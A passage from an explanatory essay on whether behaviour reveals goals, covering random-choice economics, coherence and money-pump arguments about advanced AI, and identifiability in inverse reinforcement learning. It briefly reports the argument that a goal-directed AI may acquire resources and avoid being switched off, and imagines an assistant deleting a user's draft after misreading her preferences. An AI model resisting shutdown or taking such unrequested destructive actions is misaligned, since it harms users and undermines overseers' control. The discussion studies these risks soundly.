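The bracket is what bundle s would have cost on trip t minus what the buyer spent on that trip. For Ben it is 4 − 5 = −1, whichever trip is t. U<sub>2</sub> would have to be smaller than U<sub>1</sub>, and U<sub>1</sub> smaller than U<sub>2</sub>, so no such numbers exist.

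Suppose Ben had instead bought 3 rice and 1 beans at the first prices, and 1 rice and 3 beans at the second. Each bundle cost 5 when the other would have cost 7. The inequalities now hold if both U's are 0 and both λ's are 1, and the theorem gives this function of r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans:

$$U(r,b)=\min\{\,r+2b-5,\;\; 2r+b-5\,\}$$

Each part of this formula is one day's price list with that day's spending subtracted. The formula is a compact record of Ben's receipts, and it would be strange to suppose that he carries it in his head. Other functions fit too. If we double the second part, the new function still fits both trips, but it ranks six kilos of beans above six kilos of rice, which the original ranks equally. We can't tell from the two trips which of these Ben would choose.

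Passing the test is easy when the record is short. Suppose a shopper always spends 5 and picks at random, with equal probability, from the bundles that cost exactly that. At the two price lists above, her purchases conflict only if she buys less than 1⅔ kilos of rice on the first trip and less than 1⅔ kilos of beans on the second. Each has a one-in-three chance, so she passes eight times out of nine. If she makes ten trips at each price list, her chance of passing falls to about 3 percent. A long consistent record is therefore good evidence against this sort of random choice. It is much weaker evidence that the shopper computes or stores a utility, since a habit of spending half the money on each good would pass every time.

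### Random shoppers and random traders

The random shopper comes from a 1962 article by the economist Gary Becker. According to *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, his consumers choose uniformly at random among the bundles on their budget line, and later experimenters have used the model as an alternative to rational choice. Becker showed that, as a group, such consumers buy less of a good when its price rises, which is one of the best-known predictions in economics.

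Suppose many shoppers each have 60 to spend on rice and beans, which both cost 1 a kilo, and each picks at random among the bundles that use up the money. On average they buy 30 kilos of each. If the price of rice doubles, the most rice anyone can buy falls from 60 kilos to 30, so the average falls to 15. Standard theory makes the stronger prediction that people will buy less rice even if they are compensated for the price rise. So give every shopper another 30, enough to keep buying the old average bundle. They still buy only 22.5 kilos of rice on average. Sundstrom (2014) explains that this happens because the price change pivots the set of affordable bundles, so that more of them contain little rice.

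A person who maximized the product of her rice and her beans would always spend half her money on each. She would buy 30 kilos of rice, then 15, then 22.5, the same amounts the crowd buys on average. An economist who saw only the averages would find that a simple, sensible utility function fits them perfectly, though none of the shoppers has that function or tries to choose well.

Peck (2006) proves that average demand slopes down whatever the probability distribution of the random choices, not only when it is uniform. As Peck (2004) recounts, Becker's article also considered another kind of irrational consumer, who tries to keep buying the same things as before. When a price rises, some of these consumers can no longer afford their usual bundle and have to cut back. Becker concludes that downward-sloping demand follows from a general principle that covers rational behavior and many kinds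 of irrational behavior (quoted in the newsletter Fresh Economic Thinking).

Random choosers also do well in markets. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can both name prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. In one version, a budget constraint prevented buyers from bidding more than the good was worth to them and sellers from offering it for less than their cost. In the other, the programs could trade at a loss. The budget constraint alone was enough to raise allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders actually achieve, close to 100 percent. The programs had no learning, memory or aim.

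For example, suppose one buyer values a unit at 10 and another at 6, while one seller can supply a unit at a cost of 3 and another at 8. The largest possible gain is 7, from a trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3. If all four traders avoid losses and continue until no further trade is possible, only one other result can occur. The buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 8 and the buyer at 6 buys from the seller at 3, for a total gain of 5 and an efficiency of 71 percent. Random bidding also makes the better result more likely, because the buyer at 10 can bid higher and the seller at 3 can ask for less. If traders could take losses, the buyer at 6 might also buy from the seller at 8, which would reduce the total gain by 2.

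Sunder (2022) reports in *Importance of Being Intelligent* that simulations with simple artificial traders reliably reproduce some important market outcomes, while others depend on how intelligent the traders are. The economist Israel Kirzner objected to Becker in 1962. As Econlib summarizes his argument, a market can't reach equilibrium if everyone simply accepts the going price, so at least some people must be acting purposefully. The random traders seem to weaken this objection, at least for double auctions, because they name their own prices and have no purposes. But the experimenters imposed the rule that these traders never trade at a loss, and a human trader would need some purpose or habit to follow it.

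### Money pumps

Some writers on AI risk have argued that intelligence itself will push a system toward maximizing expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest, illustrates this with a money pump. Suppose you prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. You start with an apple and pay a penny to exchange it for a cherry, another to exchange the cherry for a banana, and a third to get your apple back, so you end up where you started but three cents poorer.

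Other arguments of this type, known as coherence arguments, support other axioms. Together they seem to imply that a highly capable AI would look like an expected utility maximizer, because it would not leave itself open to such losses. This is worrying because expected utility maximizers with the wrong goals are dangerous, since acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off help achieve many goals.

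Shah published his construction to block the last step of the argument. If every policy maximizes some utility function, then even an agent that only twitches looks like a maximizer. He later added that it would be very surprising if anyone could deduce a danger to humanity from transitivity, which is nearly all the axioms require in a world without uncertainty.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step in coherence arguments. People who make these arguments often cite theorems as proof that an agent must be representable as maximizing expected utility or else risk a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Thornley found no theorem that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem don't mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments, which show how someone with inconsistent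 degrees of belief can accept bets that guarantee a loss, concern beliefs and place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money pump arguments are still available, but they rely on assumptions that an agent may not satisfy. Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But the agent may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An exploiter could try to use this gap by offering the agent the album for the egg plus a dollar, then the egg alone for the album. If the agent accepts both trades, it ends up a dollar poorer.

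The agent's preferences don't force it to make both trades, and it can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent will refuse the egg alone because it has already given up the egg with the dollar. Thornley argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, the rule protects it from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences.

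Thornley's conclusion that this agent can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is compatible with Shah's claim that every agent can, because the two concern different outcomes. Thornley's agent may choose the album over the egg plus the dollar on one occasion and the egg alone over the album on another, so no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars fits it. A utility function over whole histories does fit it, as such a function can fit any behavior. Similarly, no function of rice and beans alone fits Ben's purchases, but one that also includes prices does.

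### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks Shah's argument is valid but proves less than people think it does. In its summary of the debate, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts accepts that coherence is consistent with any history of behavior. But Grace points out that a consideration can make some behavior much less likely without making it impossible. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and an observer who can rationalize its behavior hasn't shown that those are coherent.

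She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give way. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences may have a reason to change them even though some strange utility function already fits everything it has done.

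Grace also describes an assistant program that buys a gym membership. It first offers 5 dollars a week for the basic membership, then agrees to pay 7 for one that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a dollar off in return for going only in the evenings. It ends up paying 6 dollars a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes it paid extra for. Perhaps it wanted exactly that sequence of events. But if it only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, then it has a reason to change, and so do the people who built it. She expects the change to produce a similar agent with less internal conflict, which would waste less effort and so pursue its aims more forcefully. Few agents would resolve such a conflict by coming to value one exact sequence of events.

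She cautions that coherence arguments may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. She also finds it unclear how strong the pressure toward coherence is, since humans remain incoherent in cases such as the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

The hardest objection for Grace came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a comment on her essay. Her argument needs preferences that exist apart from behavior, but her footnote defines them in terms of behavior, as a tendency to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a video game. Health points have something to do with real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but they would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a proof that good triage requires health points would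 be a great advance for medicine. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists, but denied that it would explain how a liver works. His objection means that we can't yet say precisely which systems are subject to the pressure Grace describes, though it doesn't rule that pressure out.

### The missing premise

Shah replied that Grace's argument works well enough if we assume that the agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. He denied that anyone can derive this assumption from the agent's intelligence and the principles of rationality. Grace distinguished having goals weakly, where some drive toward an outcome sometimes affects decisions, from having them strongly, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones. Shah accepted this description, and they agreed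 that the step from being intelligent to having weak goals needs some other support.

Yudkowsky disagreed in a comment he left on Shah's post years after it appeared. He thought the objection missed the argument entirely. Reinforcement learning usually scores a program on its results, so a program that ran in circles would score poorly and training would change it. Natural selection has done much the same to animals. One can always invent a creature that overwhelmingly prefers a history full of circular trades, but training in almost any environment would eliminate it.

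This argument about what training produces is reasonable and may well be right. But as another commenter replied, it supplies the premise that Shah said was missing. The full argument must first show that outcomes matter to the agent, and then show what follows if they do. Coherence arguments belong to the second step. The first step depends on how developers train AI systems, and the answer could differ from one system to another. Shah has since become more inclined to expect goal-directed AI, because he now thinks developers are more likely to reach very powerful systems through reinforcement learning.

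The premise can also hold within narrow limits. A chess program may play far better than any human and still consider only legal moves. It never tries to distract its opponent, although that might win games. Its skill at pursuing checkmate gives no reason to expect it to pursue anything outside the game.

The commenter who separated the two parts also gave the example of a classroom where students trade in a pretend stock market. The students don't care about ending up with pretend money and only want the prices to show their favorite numbers. They would pass up easy profits, and no theorem about coherent traders would describe them. Someone else replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who did want money.

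## Many rewards for one policy in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior. The researcher first fixes a model of the environment, and rewards can depend only on what the model contains, usually states, actions and the moves between states. This rules out a reward for matching one long history of twitches. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The fitted function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, but it could do that without being what the drivers were maximizing.

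### Ng and Russell's condition

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the corridor with the charger, the states are the five cells, the actions are left and right, and each action in a given cell always has the same result (moving left in cell 1 leaves the machine in cell 1). In ordinary reinforcement learning, we know the reward function and look for a good policy. In IRL, we know the policy and everything in the MDP except the reward function, and we look for a reward function that makes the policy optimal.

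Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions do this. Suppose that arriving in state s pays R(s), and write R for the whole list of payments. Let P<sub>π</sub> be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy, and P<sub>a</sub> the matrix when it always takes action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

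$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

The part on the right of the product is the value of each state under the policy, because

$$(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R = R + \gamma P_\pi R + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots$$

This adds the current reward to the expected later rewards, each discounted. Multiplying by P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub> then compares the next state under the policy with the next state under action a. So the condition is that no single departure from the policy leads to a better state.

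Suppose the machine in the corridor receives a reward of 1 for arriving at the charger, then enters an "off" state where it receives no reward. This reward function meets the condition because a step right always leads to a cell nearer the charger than a step left does.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side of the condition is also zero, so the condition holds for any policy in any environment. Every policy is then optimal because none earns more reward than another. Ng and Russell treated this kind of ambiguity as a key problem and suggested rules for choosing one reward function from the many that fit. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they preferred a function that makes the observed action much better than the next best one, and one that is small and mostly zero. These rules often lead to a sensible choice, but all the candidates fit the behavior equally well, so the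 choice adds no evidence about the agent.

### Four rewards for the corridor

Machines A, B and C all step right from every cell. Each reward function in the table makes that policy optimal in the original corridor. The middle column gives two values for a machine in cell 3, one for stepping right and one for stepping left once and then acting optimally. The last column gives the prediction for a machine in cell 3 if someone moves the charger to cell 1 and leaves the lamp over cell 5.

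| Reward | Right or left from cell 3 | Prediction after the charger moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for ending a step at the charger | 0.9 or 0.729 | Goes left to the charger |
| 1 for ending a step under the lamp | 0.9 or 0.729 | Goes right and stays under the lamp |
| −1 for each step left | 0 or −1 | Goes right and pushes at the wall |
| 0 for everything | 0 or 0 | None |

A reward of 1 for each step right doesn't belong in the table because it favors moving back and forth over docking. It would belong if the discount factor were below about 0.62, because later rewards would then be discounted too heavily for moving back and forth to beat docking. So IRL excludes some reward functions, but which ones depends on the discount factor, which the observer must know or assume.

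The five-cell model can't even express the difference between the charger reward and the lamp reward, because both are a reward for reaching cell 5. To tell them apart, a state would have to record the positions of the machine, the charger and the lamp, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states. The original runs visit only five of these. The prediction for the moved charger depends on rewards in the other 120, about which we have no data. (The agent trained in mazes with red doors posed the same problem.)

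Something similar can happen within one environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for states an optimal agent could reach but never visits, we can infer from its runs only that the rewards are too low to make a visit worthwhile.

### Changes that are harmless everywhere

Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result. As with utilities, doubling every reward is harmless in any environment. Adding the same amount to every reward is also harmless, as long as the "off" state gets it too. If it doesn't, the machine gains a reason to keep the run going. With an extra 1 for every step in the corridor, a machine in cell 4 would earn 2 by docking and 10 by wandering forever.

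A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced. We assign any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with 0 for states that end a run. The new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential Φ of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only −Φ for the starting state. The agent's choices can't affect that term, so the same policies stay optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless we assume more about the environment, any other change to the reward may make the wrong policy optimal, apart from positive linear changes such as doubling.

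Shaping can turn the reward for reaching the charger into a set of penalties for moving left. Suppose cells 1 to 4 have potentials of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are the values of heading straight for the charger from each cell, and the charger has potential 0. A step right from cell 3 now earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, the last step into the charger earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and every other step right also earns 0. A step left from cell 3 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and a step left from any other cell also earns a negative reward. The original and shaped rewards make the same policies optimal, although someone who read both lists would probably say that one machine seeks the charger and the other avoids moving left.

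This equivalence holds only if the fines are for moving from one cell to another. Many methods allow rewards to depend only on the state and the action, so they would represent the fines as being for pressing a "left" button. In the original corridor this makes no difference, but it matters if someone swaps the wires so that the left button moves the machine right. If the fines are for moving left, the best policy is then to press the left button and go to the charger, but if they are for pressing the left button, the best policy is to press the right button forever and sit against the wall in cell 1. Rawat and Rust show more generally that reward functions of this second kind can fit the observed behavior equally well and still give different predictions once the transition probabilities change.

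### Changes that are harmless only where the data came from

Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that pressing right in cell 4 takes the machine to the charger with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. If the reward is 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for slipping, the expected reward for pressing right is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the reward is −1 for reaching the charger and 8 for slipping, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It includes any change that keeps the expected reward of every action in every state the same, and so any change to the rewards for moves that can't happen. An agent that maximizes expected reward will behave identically before and after the change. But if the floor dries and the machine stops slipping, it should go to the charger under the first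 reward function and avoid it under the second.

If we know only which actions are optimal, even more changes are undetectable. We can give each state any new value Ψ(s), then choose any rewards R′ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \;\le\; \Psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Skalse and colleagues call these optimality-preserving transformations. They include potential shaping and S′-redistribution, but they also allow us to change how much worse the other actions are. If Ψ is zero everywhere in the original corridor, each step right must earn 0, but a step left can cost 0.171, 1 or a million.

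The zero reward is not in this class, because it makes left and right equally good. It meets Ng and Russell's condition only because an agent may choose between equally good actions in any way. Skalse and colleagues consider an optimal agent that takes each of its best actions at least some of the time. If we assume that the machines do the same, we can rule out the zero reward because they never step left.

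Agents that make mistakes reveal more about their rewards. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA(s,a)), where A(s,a) is 0 for the best action and minus the reward lost for any worse one. A higher β makes bad choices rarer. A maximum-entropy agent receives a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable, so it also takes every action some of the time and better ones more often.

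A Boltzmann-rational machine with a β of 10 sometimes steps left from cell 3 by mistake. Under the charger reward, a step left loses 0.171, and the machine makes that mistake about 15 percent of the time. With a fine of 1 for every step left, it would do so about once in 22,000 times. We can therefore tell these two reward functions apart by counting mistakes, although an optimal machine would behave the same way under both. We still can't distinguish the charger reward from the shaped fines, because a step left from cell 3 loses 0.171 under either one.

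Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the agent is optimal, its reward can undergo any optimality-preserving transformation and still fit its policy. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximizes entropy, only potential shaping and S′-redistribution preserve the fit. The policy determines the scale of the rewards in these cases only because the proof treats β as known. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same behavior.

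This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants an optimal policy for the environment where the data came from, since any of these reward functions will produce one. In a new environment, the ambiguity can be almost total. Suppose we assign an arbitrary number to each state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ from the old ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that some S′-redistribution of the true reward function has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment. Even unlimited data from the old environment wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

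Their result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If rewards can depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution changes nothing, although the problem with the swapped wires remains. Adversarial IRL, a method that Rawat and Rust describe, is meant to solve that problem by training one neural network to represent the reward and another to represent the potential. In one test, experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A policy that only imitated a healthy ant failed completely, while an agent using the reward from adversarial IRL learned to crawl. The proof that the method correctly separates reward from potential assumes that actions have deterministic results and that the true reward depends only on the state.

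### Observing more than one environment

The example of the swapped wires suggests that we can reduce the ambiguity by watching the agent with both wirings. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, comes from the choice of scale and zero point, and from the fact that a constant reward makes every behavior optimal. Experimental ambiguity remains when two reward functions lead to the same behavior in the environments we have observed but would lead to different behavior in some other environment.

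Amin and Singh show how to remove the experimental kind if rewards depend only on the state and the experimenter can set the transition probabilities however she likes. She first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, between staying in one state and moving to the other. Each such experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and she can find the worst state in the same way. In every other state, she then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it forever to either the best or the worst state. She adjusts the odds until the two options are equally good, as we did for Ana's concert ticket. Because she can test all the states at once, she needs only about log(d/ε) experiments for d states and a precision of ε. With 100 states and a precision of one hundredth of the range of rewards, about twenty experiments would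 be enough.

Real experimenters have much less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the experimenter saw the agent's policy in only one maze, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error was about 0.27 on average. With mazes chosen at random, it was 0.97 at best.

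Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study maximum-entropy agents and let rewards depend on actions as well as states. They show why one environment is not enough. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any value v(s) for each state. Then π is optimal for the reward function

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

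where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus and T gives the transition probabilities. The policy places no limits on v, so one number per state remains free. If we set v to zero everywhere, the reward for an action is just λ times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This is much like the twitching robot's utility function, since it gives high rewards to whatever the agent usually does. Rawat and Rust point out that it fits any observed behavior perfectly.

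Two environments are often enough to rule out most of these reward functions. Suppose two agents face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two problems differ enough, either no single reward function fits both policies or the one that fits is unique up to an added constant. The hypothesis that the agents share a reward function can therefore fail, which is impossible with one environment because the formula supplies a reward for every policy.

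Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an easy test for whether the two environments differ enough. For each action, they write the matrices I − γ<sub>1</sub>T<sup>1</sup> and I − γ<sub>2</sub>T<sup>2</sup> side by side, where T<sup>1</sup> and T<sup>2</sup> are that action's transition matrices in the two environments. They then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. The 2n unknowns are the two agents' values for the n states, and a rank of 2n − 1 leaves only one degree of freedom, the constant.

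If the agents share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. Suppose that in every state, all actions lead to equally good states. If this is possible only when every state has the same value, the policies determine the reward. The corridor meets this condition. In cell 1, left and right lead to equally good states only if cell 2 is worth as much as cell 1. In cell 2, they do so only if cell 3 is worth as much as cell 1. Likewise, cell 3 requires cell 4 to equal cell 2, and cell 4 requires the charger to equal cell 3, so all five have the same value. We could therefore recover the reward by watching two maximum-entropy machines that share it, one more patient than the other.

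If part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, we can't recover the full reward no matter how many agents we observe. For example, if an agent gets a bonus on sunny days but can't affect the weather, the bonus never changes its choices. We may not need to know about such a bonus, though. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards fitted in two environments are guaranteed to give an optimal policy in a third if and only if observing an agent there would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. In their simulations of a windy grid, they never recovered the reward function, but a function that fitted four agents used to different winds was enough to train an optimal policy for new winds. In a model of a company's investments, they recovered the reward exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities.

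These results are much stronger than one environment allows, but they require a lot of prior knowledge. The observer has to know the policies, the discount factors and λ, and to know or closely estimate the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues note that using estimates requires the equations not to be too sensitive to small errors. It may also be hard to find two agents with exactly the same reward function. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent instead as its environment changes, which works only if its reward function stays fixed.

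Another option is to ask people which of two stretches of behavior is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons can determine the reward of every possible move, if people make mistakes more often when the two stretches are close in value. Perfectly reliable comparisons reveal less, because they show only which stretch is better, not by how much. But the recovered reward function reflects the preferences of the people making the comparisons, not those of the agent they are watching.

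### A reward for machine A

All these results assume that the agent is at least approximately optimizing some reward function. Rolland and colleagues cite work showing that no reward function can express certain tasks, and they avoid this problem by explicitly assuming that their expert is optimizing one.

Machine A's single instruction amounts to pressing the right button. It would do so every time, even if we swapped the wires, moved the charger or made the floor slippery. If rewards can depend on actions, a penalty for pressing the left button fits A's behavior in every environment we could build. Each new environment can rule out alternatives such as the charger reward and the lamp reward, so the evidence for the penalty seems to grow, even though nothing in A represents a penalty or compares one button with the other.

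If rewards can depend only on states, swapping the wires rules out every reward function for machine A except those that make its choices irrelevant. The swap doesn't change which cells the machine can reach or what they are worth, but A now goes to the left wall instead of the charger. Both policies can be optimal only if left and right are equally good in every cell, so all five cells must have the same value, as with the two discount factors. This is about as close as IRL can come to finding that A has no goal. Even then, Amin and Singh allow an algorithm to return any reward function if the true one is constant, because an agent with a constant reward might behave in any way.

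Machine C would look just as indifferent if its map didn't show that the wires had been swapped. It would keep pressing the right button to reach the charger, and end up at the left wall with A. IRL of this kind assumes the agent knows how its environment works, so it would treat C's mistake about the wires as a lack of interest in the charger.

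## Inferring goals when reasoning and beliefs are also unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that agents reason well and know their environment, but people often do neither. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A method that attributes her lateness to random error can't distinguish whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A method that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant using that method might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

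### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate what an agent wants from how it turns its wants into actions. The reward function R represents what the agent wants. The planner p takes any reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she knows the entire policy and how the environment works, so she can predict everything the agent will do and would learn nothing more by watching it for longer.

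Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. So if we know nothing about the planner, behavior places no limits on the reward. Observing an optimal agent in more environments removed most of the ambiguity, but it need not remove any here, because such a planner can return whatever the agent does in each environment.

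Each pair in the table makes a machine step right from every cell of the original corridor, but someone who wanted to help the machine would do something different in each case:

| Planner | Reward | How to help the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "step right" for any reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for a step right, 0 for a step left | Let it step right |
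| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for a step right, 0 for a step left | Make it step left |
| Finds the route with the highest discounted reward | 1 for reaching the charger | Bring it to the charger |
| Finds the route with the lowest discounted reward | −1 for reaching the charger | Keep it away from the charger |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The greedy pair uses the same sort of reward as the twitching robot, 1 for doing whatever the policy does. A planner that looked ahead would never dock, but a greedy one considers only the next step. The fourth pair is the natural account of machine C, and the fifth reverses both its reward and its planner. Moving the charger to cell 1 doesn't distinguish these two, because machine C would go left and so would a machine whose reward penalized reaching the charger and whose planner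 always chose the worst action by that reward.

The stakes are high for anyone who acts on the agent's behalf. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best total reward available and the total it can expect to get. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for agents whose reward signal is corrupt: whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. To see why, write V for expected total reward and add up a policy's regret under R and under −R:

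$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R)=\max_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}-\min_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}$$

A policy's regret under R is the best possible total under R minus the policy's own total, and its regret under −R is its own total minus the worst possible total under R. The two regrets therefore add up to the gap between best and worst. If we choose the R with the widest gap, that gap is the largest regret possible, and one of the two regrets must be at least half of it. For example, suppose a helper can carry the machine to a place worth 1 under R, carry it to a place worth −1, or leave it somewhere worth 0. Carrying it to the first place has no regret under R but a regret of 2 under −R. Leaving it alone has a regret of 1 under both, and no choice has a lower worst case.

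This bound is for the worst case. A helper who has good reason to think −R is very unlikely can expect to do much better, so she needs to know what could give her such a reason.

### Why the shortest description doesn't settle it

Most of us would dismiss the charger-hating machine as far-fetched. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, seems to justify this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any pair that fits the behavior also gives us the policy, since we only have to apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. And once we have the policy, a few more instructions turn it into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, which we can write as p<sub>π</sub>,

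$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

for every pair (p, R) that fits, where c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the extra instructions. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest pair there is. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original because it takes only two more minus signs, one on the reward and one inside the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of a shopper would have to include how much this bias changed the price she would pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. Judgments of rationality also vary between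 cultures, and some people changed their minds about the Allais gambles after hearing an argument for one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from errors without finding one.

These arguments show that a sensible pair would be long, but not that it would be longer than the degenerate pairs. Human behavior comes from an enormous, messy brain, so any program that reproduces it will be long, and the degenerate pairs must contain such a program too. If the shortest such program happens to compute actions from wants and beliefs, the sensible pair is about as short as the degenerate ones, so the conjecture could be false. Even then, simplicity would favor the sensible pair only slightly at best.

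Physics also allows a degenerate split between laws and starting conditions, in which the starting conditions contain the universe's whole history and the laws do nothing. Occam's razor is still useful in physics because physicists have only part of that history and use simplicity to predict the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has the finished policy, so she has nothing left to predict. Simplicity would help her too if she had only a partial record. If machine C reached the charger in a thousand different mazes, a program with a search and a target would be much shorter than a list of its moves, and it would also predict its moves in the next maze.

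Even if she found that program, she still wouldn't know which part of it to call the reward. She could call the whole program a planner, give it a reward of zero, and make the same predictions. The two ways of labeling the program differ only in what they imply about how to help the machine. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes modeling people to predict them from working out their preferences to satisfy them.

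The result also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages that can express steps such as negation in a few symbols. We could choose a language with human ideas about bias built into it, but that choice would be an assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalizing slow programs, which doesn't help because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

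The reversed pair may be partly a matter of notation. Engineers often write planners that minimize a quantity, as machine C does when it looks for the shortest route. "Minimize a reward of −1 for docking" could describe the same mechanism as "maximize a reward of 1 for docking", much as Zynda's numbers from 1 to 10 could describe ordinary probabilities. The difference becomes serious when someone else takes −R to be the machine's goal and tries to increase −R.

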